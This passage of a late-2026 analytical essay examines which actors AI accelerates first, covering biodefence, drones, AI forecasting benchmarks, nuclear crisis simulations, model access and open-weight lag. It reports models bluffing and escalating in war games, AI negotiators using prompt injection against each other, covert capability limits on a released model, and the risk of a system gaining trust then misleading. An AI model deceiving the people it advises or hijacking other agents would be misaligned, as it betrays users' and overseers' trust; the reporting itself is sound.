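So AI helped novices gain knowledge much more than practical skill. This fits materials science, where prediction has sped up far more than making materials. But the laboratory trial was in mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so it is only weak evidence that AI in late 2026 gives novices little help.

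A biological attack could spread by itself, while defenders have to reach people one at a time. The main defences differ in what slows them down:

- *Detection.* Software can quickly compare genetic material from sewage or patients with known germs and flag anything unusual. But somebody has to collect samples in enough places. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak 15 days sooner means responding when there are an eighth as many.
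- *Vaccines.* Moderna designed its COVID vaccine in about two days in January 2020, so faster design would have saved almost nothing. Testing, manufacturing and delivery took most of the time. AI could help more against a disease for which nobody yet knows how to make a vaccine.
- *Air cleaning.* Filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can work against a germ that nobody has identified. If each infected person normally infects two others, then cutting transmission by more than half makes the outbreak shrink. Builders can install this equipment before anything happens, but they have to do it building by building.

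AI may speed up detection first, but air cleaning could protect people sooner in an outbreak if it is already in place. The value of air cleaning depends much more on spending than on research. Defenders have some advantages too, because they can work openly, share results and buy equipment at scale, while an attacker has to hide.

### Drones

Military drones combine software, which can change overnight, with hardware, which factories have to build. The war in Ukraine shows how quickly the advantage can pass from one side to the other.

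Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024. Cheap drones with explosives made it dangerous to drive a tank or even a supply truck near the front. Both armies responded by jamming the radio signals that connect a drone to its pilot. Jamming also worked against some much more expensive weapons. The share of American satellite-guided artillery shells that hit their targets fell below 10% within months.

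Attackers then found ways around the jamming. Some drones now trail a thin optical cable, many kilometres long, that carries the pilot's commands without radio. Others use AI to follow a target during the last part of the flight, after the radio link fails. Engineers can copy new guidance software to thousands of drones in a day if the drones already have suitable cameras and chips. Defenders have to respond with physical equipment such as nets over roads, guns and more drones, so an advance in AI guidance probably favours attack at first.

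Cheap hardware can reverse that advantage. Suppose an army launches 100 long-range drones that cost $35,000 each, or $3.5 million in all. Shooting each one down with a $4 million missile would cost the defender $400 million, while sending two $3,000 interceptor drones at each would cost $600,000. These prices are roughly realistic, and Ukraine has used interceptor drones because they cost less. Better AI could help interceptors find and chase their targets, so the same guidance software might favour attack at the front and defence over cities.

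The defender still needs interceptors in the right places. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them close to air bases deep inside Russia and damaged several bombers, including some that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia had air defences, but it couldn't protect every airfield against a short-range attack from an unexpected direction. If AI let one person direct many drones, such attacks would need fewer people. The defender has to guard every base, and even with the best software, factories need months or years to build enough interceptors.

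## Can AI speed up forecasting, planning and negotiation?

Ukraine's drone raid on Russia's air bases took more than a year and a half to prepare, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. Planners had to study the bases, predict how Russia would react, choose a plan and get the trucks into position. AI could shorten the study and planning much more than the time needed to move the trucks.

Other strategic work, such as negotiating a trade treaty, involves similar steps. The steps differ in how soon people learn whether they did them well. Developers need that feedback to train AI systems, and users need it to decide how far to trust them.

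| Step | What shows whether the work was good | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Another source confirms or contradicts a fact | Minutes to months, though nobody may ever notice a missing fact |
| Forecasting | The event happens or doesn't | Days to decades |
| Generating options | Experts judge the ideas, and somebody tries one | Days for the judgement, never for options nobody tries |
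| Testing plans | A simulation or war game produces an outcome | Hours in the game, years in reality |
| Bargaining | The parties sign a deal, then keep it or break it | Hours to decades |
| Deciding | People live with the consequences | Years, and nobody sees what the alternative would have brought |

Company earnings are almost ideal for training a forecaster, because thousands of companies report exact results every three months. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared a start-up's AI with Wall Street's estimates 50 times, and the AI won 40 times. Some of those wins may have been easy, because most large American companies report slightly higher earnings than analysts predict, so a forecaster can often win by guessing a little higher.

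### How good are AI forecasters?

In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest for people and machines on the forecasting website Metaculus. It was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

The Cup rewards persistence as well as skill, because entrants can earn points on every question they answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot came 37th of 551 entrants in summer 2025. It also came 37th among the 51 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, so nearly everyone it beat had skipped at least a quarter of them.

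Metaculus also runs a fairer comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and combines each group's answers into a team forecast. To score the bots, Metaculus divides the probability they gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. If the professionals gave the outcome 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20.

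The table uses the bot team's scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each average into a single imaginary question on which the professionals gave the right outcome a 60% probability.

| Season | Bots' average score | What the bots would have given the right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
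| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The gap in summer 2026 was so small that two equally good teams would usually differ by more through luck alone. The spring result was also close. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

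The best individual people still have a slight edge over the bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of bots for a team also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

AI's main advantage in forecasting is speed. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. A team of top human forecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). So far, AI lets more people get a very good forecast quickly and cheaply, but its forecasts are only about as accurate as the best that people could already make.

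### Are the tests fair?

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. It squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome, so an 80% forecast gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. It then averages these penalties and converts the result to a scale on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and the average person 62.8.

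The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on an estimate of how hard today's questions would have been for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters mostly worked alone, although teams predict better than individuals.

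Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but its concern about ForecastBench is harder to dismiss. The benchmark takes many questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and has shown forecasters the current price, which they could copy. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 442 of 527 forecasters had done worse than the price and none had clearly beaten it.

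Copying a good market's forecast is sensible but adds no new information, and there is no market price to copy when an official asks about a secret weapons programme. The Metaculus comparison is stronger evidence of independent skill, because the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers.

### Rare events and "what if" questions

Tournaments mostly use clear questions that can be settled within months. Governments also need forecasts of wars and pandemics, which are rare, and a good tournament record is much weaker evidence of accuracy on those.

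Suppose each of 100 unrelated disasters has a 1% chance of happening this year. One forecaster gives each of them 1%, and another gives each 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score even though their probabilities are ten times too low. If exactly one happens, the average squared penalty is 0.00990 for the first forecaster and 0.00998 for the second. That difference would be too small to notice among ordinary questions. The logarithmic score penalizes the mistake more, but only after a disaster has happened.

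Leaders also want to know what an action would change, such as whether sending troops to a border would make war less likely. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary forecasting questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Researchers expect gradual improvement.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Governments send troops where war already looks likely, so war may be more common after troop movements even if the troops help to prevent it. To test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes, which they can't do with a real border crisis.

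Forecasters have done especially badly on AI itself. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters underestimate its progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One such miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, but repeated yearly underestimates are a reason to doubt that better forecasting will give much warning of an intelligence explosion.

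### War games and simulated crises

AI can also play out a plan against a simulated opponent. Planners get a result quickly, but they usually have no correct answer to compare it with.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise governments in 151 scenarios involving nuclear weapons. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis. The model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues changed the country and added sentences about the danger to produce 9,514 prompts, then asked each one five times with the options in random order.

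In the crises, the models chose a nuclear option between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of both nuclear use (1.9%) and no escalation (58%). Looking only at a model's average aggression can therefore miss its most dangerous answers.

All five answers to a prompt matched in only 43% of cases. This is a demanding test, since a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time would give five matching answers only about 44% of the time. Still, an official who asks once may not realise that asking again could produce a different answer. The advice also depended on the country, with seven of the eight models choosing nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which may or may not be good strategy.

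Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied longer crises by having three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models bluffed without being told to. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence.

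The game itself may have encouraged this, because every game had a winner and 86% ended in a knockout, whereas both sides can lose a real nuclear war. But models could also be more aggressive than national-security experts in an earlier US–China war game, which Jensen and colleagues summarise. These studies used models that are now several versions old, so they are better evidence about how to test an AI adviser than about how the newest ones behave. For now, AI seems more useful for finding moves that planners have missed than for predicting how a crisis would end.

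Bad advice does more damage when people follow it too readily. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and overreliance levelled off among those who knew it well. A short training course could therefore make officials trust AI more without teaching them when to doubt it.

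### Mediation and bargaining

The best evidence on mediation comes from an experiment that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups that discussed divisive political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The group then criticised the winning draft, and the AI revised it.

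Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups' views moved closer together. An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions as easily as five, so it could make large consultations much faster. But the participants had little at stake, whereas two governments that want the same island have conflicting interests as well as differences over wording.

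Bargaining gives quicker feedback. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reported on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm negotiators generally did better, and dominant ones were especially good at winning a large share of the value. Some used *prompt injection*, in which one AI's message contains instructions meant to control the other AI. A government that used AI to negotiate would therefore have to protect the AI from the other side's messages.

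AI could prepare proposals for a treaty overnight. But a government still has to consult its allies and persuade its parliament, and the other side has to be willing to make a deal.

### A missile crisis in 31 hours

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a century running ten times faster to illustrate what happens when people can't keep up with their tools. In it, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote of the real crisis that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

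The recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers lasted 43 hours, as Payne notes, which is longer than the whole of the faster crisis. AI could do more analysis in the time available. The models in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words, three times as many as those meetings produced. But a president reading 250 words a minute would need 52 hours to read them all. A summary would solve that problem, but the president would have to put more trust in whatever wrote it.

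MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course, only faster. The danger comes from *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up but people don't. Crises wouldn't all shrink to a tenth of their length, since ships would still take days to cross the Atlantic, but institutions would have to deal with new weapons much more often. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb. If diplomacy had taken just as long while technology moved ten times as fast, the treaty would have come after 230 years of technical progress at the normal pace.

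Suppose a defence ministry spends 40 days analysing a rival's new missile, 20 days agreeing on a response with allies and 20 days getting approval. AI that makes the analysis ten times as fast cuts the total from 80 days to 44. The ministry could save another 20 days by not consulting its allies, and it would feel more pressure to do so if events were moving faster.

Time pressure can also change how AI behaves. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended crisis but won 75% of those with a deadline, because it became far more aggressive when time was running out. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with deadlines. The samples are small, but they suggest that governments should test AI advisers in crises with deadlines as well as in open-ended ones.

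### Could better judgement come before AGI?

Forethought tentatively expects AI to change how people understand the world and make decisions before anything like superintelligent agents exists. Strategic foresight might become as ordinary as a weather forecast or a web search. Governments could then avoid some serious mistakes and cooperate more easily. The forecasting results support part of this view, because AI matched top forecasters on many questions in the same year that Kirgis and colleagues found that it did badly at open-ended AI research.

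Good forecasts still leave open who should decide. A forecast might put the chance of war at 5% if a country defends an ally, but someone must still judge whether to accept that risk. Citizens may accept a painful decision from a parliament they can vote out but refuse the same decision from a machine. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Keeping humans in charge limits how much AI can speed up decisions, but officials can still use better information, as they already use economic statistics.

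Harford points out that officials also benefit from making forecasts themselves. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Someone who only reads the AI's number misses that benefit. De Neufville is more hopeful because AI can also explain the reasons behind a forecast and explore alternatives, and decision-makers rarely know what to do with a single probability.

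Rivals will get the same tools, which cancels some of the advantage but not all of it. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning all the land, each expects 70 − 15 = 55 from war. No division gives both sides 55, so they may fight. If an accurate forecast convinces both that the odds are even, each expects only 50 − 15 = 35 from war, and both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than that.

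The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why states have trouble reaching such a shared view. They hide their strengths and weaknesses and gain by exaggerating their resolve. AI can't remove those motives. Each side might also suspect that the other had tampered with the forecast.

They would have some reason to worry. A system could earn people's trust by answering a thousand checkable questions correctly, then mislead them about something they have no way to check. If many governments used the same model, they could all make the same mistake. A forecast can also cause what it predicts, for example if a trusted system puts the chance of war at 60% and both armies mobilise in response. Harford is troubled that some of the world's most powerful companies would control these systems. Forethought recognises that AI could manipulate people's judgement instead of improving it, and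 suggests measuring which tools deserve trust. Public records of past forecasts can show which tools are reliable on inflation or election results, but not on events that happen once in a generation.

Early gains therefore seem most likely where officials already act on frequent forecasts, for example by sending food to a region before a drought. Cooperation between rivals will probably take longer to improve, because they would first have to agree on which AI system to trust.

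## Who would be sped up first?

How much AI speeds up people and organisations depends on five things: access to the strongest models, computing power, data, laboratories or factories where they can test and make things, and the freedom to change how they work. For example, if a two-person start-up and a foreign ministry ask the same model for the same forecast, the start-up can act on the answer that afternoon, while the ministry may have to wait for a committee. But the ministry's secret reports let it ask a much better question.

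Nobody has measured all the main groups on these five, so the table gives a judgement of typical cases in late 2026.

| Actor | Strongest models | Computing power | Data | Laboratories or factories | Freedom to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | First access, including unreleased models | Very large, but still scarce | Code, experiments, customer use | Few besides data centres | High |
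| Start-ups | Public models, sometimes more by arrangement | Small | Little | Few, though some build automated laboratories | Very high |
| Large firms | Public models, some restricted ones | As much as they will pay for | Large private records | Often many | Low to medium |
| Universities | Mostly public models | Small | Specialised | Many, mostly run by hand | Medium |
| Armed forces | By contract, sometimes on secret networks | Large budgets, slow to install | Secret and hard to share | Test ranges, with contractors' factories | Low in peace, higher in war |
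| Civil services | By contract | Medium | Tax, health and census records | Few | Low |
| Individuals | Public models | Very small | Little | None | Very high |

AI companies have the best access to models and computing power and the most freedom to change, and their main work needs little else. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that these companies are trying to automate AI research before other jobs such as legal work. He therefore expects most people to be working much as they do today when superintelligence first appears inside a company. METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast is consistent with AI research being automated first. It is less certain that most other work will have changed little by then, because many programmers and mathematicians outside these companies already work much faster too.

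For everyone else, slow adoption can matter more than having a weaker model. Suppose a bank gets the best model on the day of its release, then takes 12 months to approve it, connect it to the bank's records and retrain staff. A start-up uses a free model that is three months behind and reorganises its work in one month. The start-up gains speed after four months, and the bank after 12.

There is little good evidence on how common such delays are. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that some early surveys of AI agents in office work suggested higher productivity and others almost no effect. Some identified badly organised company data as an obstacle. The surveys predate the models of 2026, but even better models can organise a company's data only if they are given access to it.

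### Who may use the strongest models?

More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the two companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees doubt that the companies can release these models safely, and some want to keep future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders can't measure the gap, but an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

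Not every unreleased model is a great advance. In August, Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. It was better than the company's best released model at many internal tasks, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the improvement was smaller than the one Mythos had brought earlier in the year. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 and said it routinely trains exploratory models for its own use.

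Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model at the same price and is open to everyone, but its safeguards limit its help with cybersecurity and biology. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A physicist without approval therefore loses almost nothing, but a biologist may lose help with a crucial step. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Anthropic's own scientists used an earlier, unrestricted version of Mythos to make protein design about ten times as fast.

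AI research has also been restricted. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly made the model give weaker answers to requests for help with building frontier AI systems. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised and made the restriction visible (Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, which he said would increase the imbalance of power.

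Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the people most willing to break its rules. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead could restrict access in the same way. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* argues that the motive matters less than who gets to decide, and calls decisions about access "a new form of power".

A small organisation can gain a great deal if an AI company gives it access to a non-public model. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up, ran its own research system on such a model from Anthropic and proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008. The theorem is about yes-or-no questions on random data. It shows that for most such data, a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Four researchers had proved a special case in August. In November, PSI's *A proof of the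 Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reported that the system found a full proof on the third day of a run and that the proof passed checking in Lean, a proof-verification program.

It is unclear how much credit the start-up, PSI, deserves. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he doesn't know what PSI's software added to the model. He had been surprised that the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release, and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If so, PSI solved a problem that OpenAI had failed to solve with vastly more computing power, either because Anthropic's model was stronger or because PSI used it better. Either way, PSI needed a model that most of its competitors couldn't get.

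Armed forces face a different problem, because a supplier may refuse some uses. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused a request on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A rich army can switch suppliers quickly if another leading company is willing, but it has less choice if its country has no such company.

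### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

People can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers, so its developer can't later take it away. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

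Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

These lags understate how far outsiders are behind an AI company's own staff, who use new models first. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos, with safeguards, almost three months after giving the model to a handful of organisations. If an open-weight model took another three months to catch up, its users would be about six months behind the insiders. If a company never releases a model, there is no public score to measure the lag against.

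A lag that stays the same in months can also become more serious as progress speeds up. By Mozilla's figures, closed models can complete tasks twice as long every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long. But Mozilla also finds that open-weight models are now improving faster than closed ones, which would shrink the gap if it continued. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so its optimism deserves some caution.

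The supply of open-weight models also depends on politics. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about the dangers of powerful open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that the two companies would benefit if their open competitors faced more scrutiny. According to Mozilla, the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

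### Do cheap models spread the gains?

One view is that AI will soon speed up nearly everyone, because good models keep getting cheaper. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it read and $50 per million that it wrote. Five months later, the more capable Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40. A historian could have it read 5 million tokens of old letters and write 500,000 tokens of notes for $60. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best open-weight models can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed ones at a fraction of the cost.

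Cheap models also help people large companies would ignore. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers photograph cassava leaves, and a small model on their phones identifies the disease without a network connection.

The opposite view is that the need for computing power will concentrate the gains. In June 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to lease a planned data centre in Ohio that could cost more than $500 billion. Google, which designs its own AI chips, still agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips and other equipment, according to Transformer. That is about $11 billion a year, far more than a university could pay.

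Which view is right depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. Suppose a university can afford ten attempts at a problem and an AI company can afford 1,000. Both use the same model, each attempt is independent, and a computer can check whether an answer is correct.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | University, 10 attempts | AI company, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
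| 1% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

The company's extra computing power makes almost no difference on easy problems, but it is decisive on the harder problems in the middle rows. Both will probably fail in the last row.

OpenAI's mathematics results fit this pattern. The average result in its October release took little computing, while the Navier–Stokes problem took thousands of agents. But the October results came from an unreleased model, so an outsider could not have produced them with computing alone.

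Extra attempts help much less if nobody can quickly tell which one is right. A company that asks for 1,000 business strategies, for example, has no quick way to find the best one. The gains from computing power should therefore be largest in mathematics, software and chip design, where computers can do much of the checking. Attempts by the same model also often share the same mistakes, so the real advantage of extra attempts is smaller than the table suggests.

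The gains from everyday work will probably spread widely, while a few organisations make the hardest discoveries first. A better model can later move a problem from the third row to the first, so others can solve it too, but by then the leaders can work on harder ones. Training a frontier model is even more concentrated than using one, because a few attempts on a small computer can't replace one enormous training run.

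### What happens to national laboratories?

Governments have long gathered mathematicians, programmers and expensive instruments in national laboratories. DeBardeleben expects these laboratories to lose their advantage first in work that needs only computers and public information. Their instruments don't help with proving theorems, for example, so people elsewhere can do that work if they have AI models, computing power and expert reviewers.

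The laboratories keep an advantage where research needs rare instruments, controlled materials or protected data. The American nuclear weapons laboratories, for example, hold secret records that no start-up could assemble. AI might make these records much easier to search. Researchers could also use measurements from an old programme to test an AI system's predictions in a new one, if somebody recorded how the instruments were calibrated.

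Another advantage of these laboratories is that they have the authority to accept an experiment's risks and can answer for the result. DeBardeleben works at a national laboratory and so has a reason to stress the lasting value of such laboratories, but the point about instruments and secret data seems sound.

Owning a scarce instrument gives a lab influence more easily than it speeds up the lab's research. Suppose an X-ray facility can run 200 experiments a year and receives 600 proposals. If AI raises the number of proposals to 6,000, the facility can choose better ones, but it has ten times as many to review and still runs only 200 experiments. DeBardeleben recommends describing instruments in a form that AI agents can use and letting agents run low-risk experiments within fixed limits. Young scientists would still need practice with real instruments and failed analyses, because they learn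 judgement partly from the routine work that AI takes over.

### Which countries gain first?

The two companies with the strongest known models are American, and the US government can influence who uses those models. On 12 June 2026 it imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't immediately check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 first, after the government approved their access on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In Axios's *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives said they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

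The US government also has a programme to speed up its own science, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. It is meant to connect AI with the Department of Energy's supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories, and it builds on the assets that DeBardeleben thinks will stay scarce. The department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which is much less than the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely. In October 2026 Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence that is too new to judge (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner).

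China's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan calls for AI throughout science, industry and public services, and aims for more than 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027. Mozilla estimates that Chinese open-weight models are about four months behind the American frontier (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). American export controls limit China's supply of the best AI chips, which should hinder training new models and solving problems that need thousands of attempts much more than running a small model on a factory line. China could therefore speed up early in manufacturing, where it already has more factories than any other country, even while it trails in AI research.

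Theft could close the gap in models faster than research would. Security experts at AI companies told Kokotajlo that a determined Chinese effort to steal models would be very hard to stop. China would still need chips to run them.

The European Union has many good laboratories and factories but little computing power. Negele and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that Europe hosted 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, that its AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and that its use of AI was probably somewhat behind America's. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*. The Ohio data centre alone could cost more than ten times as much as all seven.

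The EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, as EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*. If Europe starts from 5% and the world total grows fivefold by then, Europe's capacity would have to grow 15-fold. Even then, Europeans would depend on foreign models unless their own companies caught up. More computing power in Europe would not have restored Fable 5 in June, although it would have let Europeans run open-weight models instead.

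## How would the order change the strategic situation before superintelligence?

A lead in factories or secret AI models matters only if it lasts long enough for someone to use it. How long it lasts depends on what else AI changes before much stronger systems arrive. Forethought sketches three paths that differ in what comes before AGI.

On the *silent intelligence explosion* path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. AGI then arrives in a world much like today's, with the same governments and armies in charge. But the company with the breakthrough may soon be more powerful than any of them, and nobody has much experience with human-level AI agents. It would help to be ready to hand AI safety research over to AI, because people would be too slow, and to have a plan for a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Most other preparation can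 wait for superintelligent AI, which could do it better if it is safe.

On the *turbocharged economy* path, AI agents take over larger and larger tasks in many industries, and research speeds up in every field but still needs people. By the time AGI arrives, a few people have become enormously rich, many others have lost their jobs, and AI is a major political issue. Governments may struggle to keep up with companies, and different groups may be in power. But people have learned by trial and error how to live with AI agents. The useful preparation is to write laws for them, protect the balance of power between groups of people, and keep liberal governments effective and legitimate.

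On the *epistemics first* path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Power shifts toward those who use the best systems, because they understand their situation better than anyone can today. Large groups might reach agreements that are impossible now. Planners should therefore prepare ambitious forms of cooperation and rely less on plans that assume groups will still make decisions as they do today.

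This path could also go badly. Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote Forethought's article, agreed with a reader that it matters who gets the tools first. The reader imagined an authoritarian government using superior strategic insight to make its power permanent. The government wouldn't need to mislead its citizens, and they might never learn that the tools existed.

Parts of all three paths appeared in 2026. AI roughly matched professional forecasters, engineers rebuilt large programs in days or months, and Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast while most of the evidence stayed secret.

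### Is it best to plan for the silent path?

Someone could accept all this and still prepare only for a silent explosion. AGI might come too fast for other technologies to spread, so plans for a transformed economy would be wasted. Preparation might also achieve the most in a silent explosion, because few other people would be working on the problem, the stakes would be extremely high, and the world would still be familiar enough to plan for.

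The second argument can hold even if the silent path is unlikely. Suppose that path has a 25% chance, and a year of work prevents three times as much harm there as on the other paths. Work on the silent path and work on the others then have equal expected value, because 25% times three equals 75% times one. If work on the silent path prevented five times as much harm, it would have the higher expected value.

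Forethought replies that early changes offer leverage too. Only people alive before those changes can shape them, whereas later problems will attract more people and a vast amount of AI labour. Early changes are also easier to predict. Forethought also thinks that, in practice, people are often badly placed to help in a sudden explosion. It suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easy to picture.

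The reply about later labour is weakest on the silent path, where the extra help would arrive only when there was hardly any time left to use it. METR's finding of faster progress has also made a rapid explosion more plausible than it was when Forethought wrote in December 2025. But the explosion would no longer be silent, because the US government has already restricted access to two AI models and called for urgent upgrades to encryption. Plans for a fast explosion should therefore assume that governments are already paying attention.

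### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, had an earlier version of this dispute. In 2018 Christiano argued that weaker AI would transform the world before the strongest systems existed. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double. People called Christiano's view "slow takeoff", although it implies that AI has large effects sooner.

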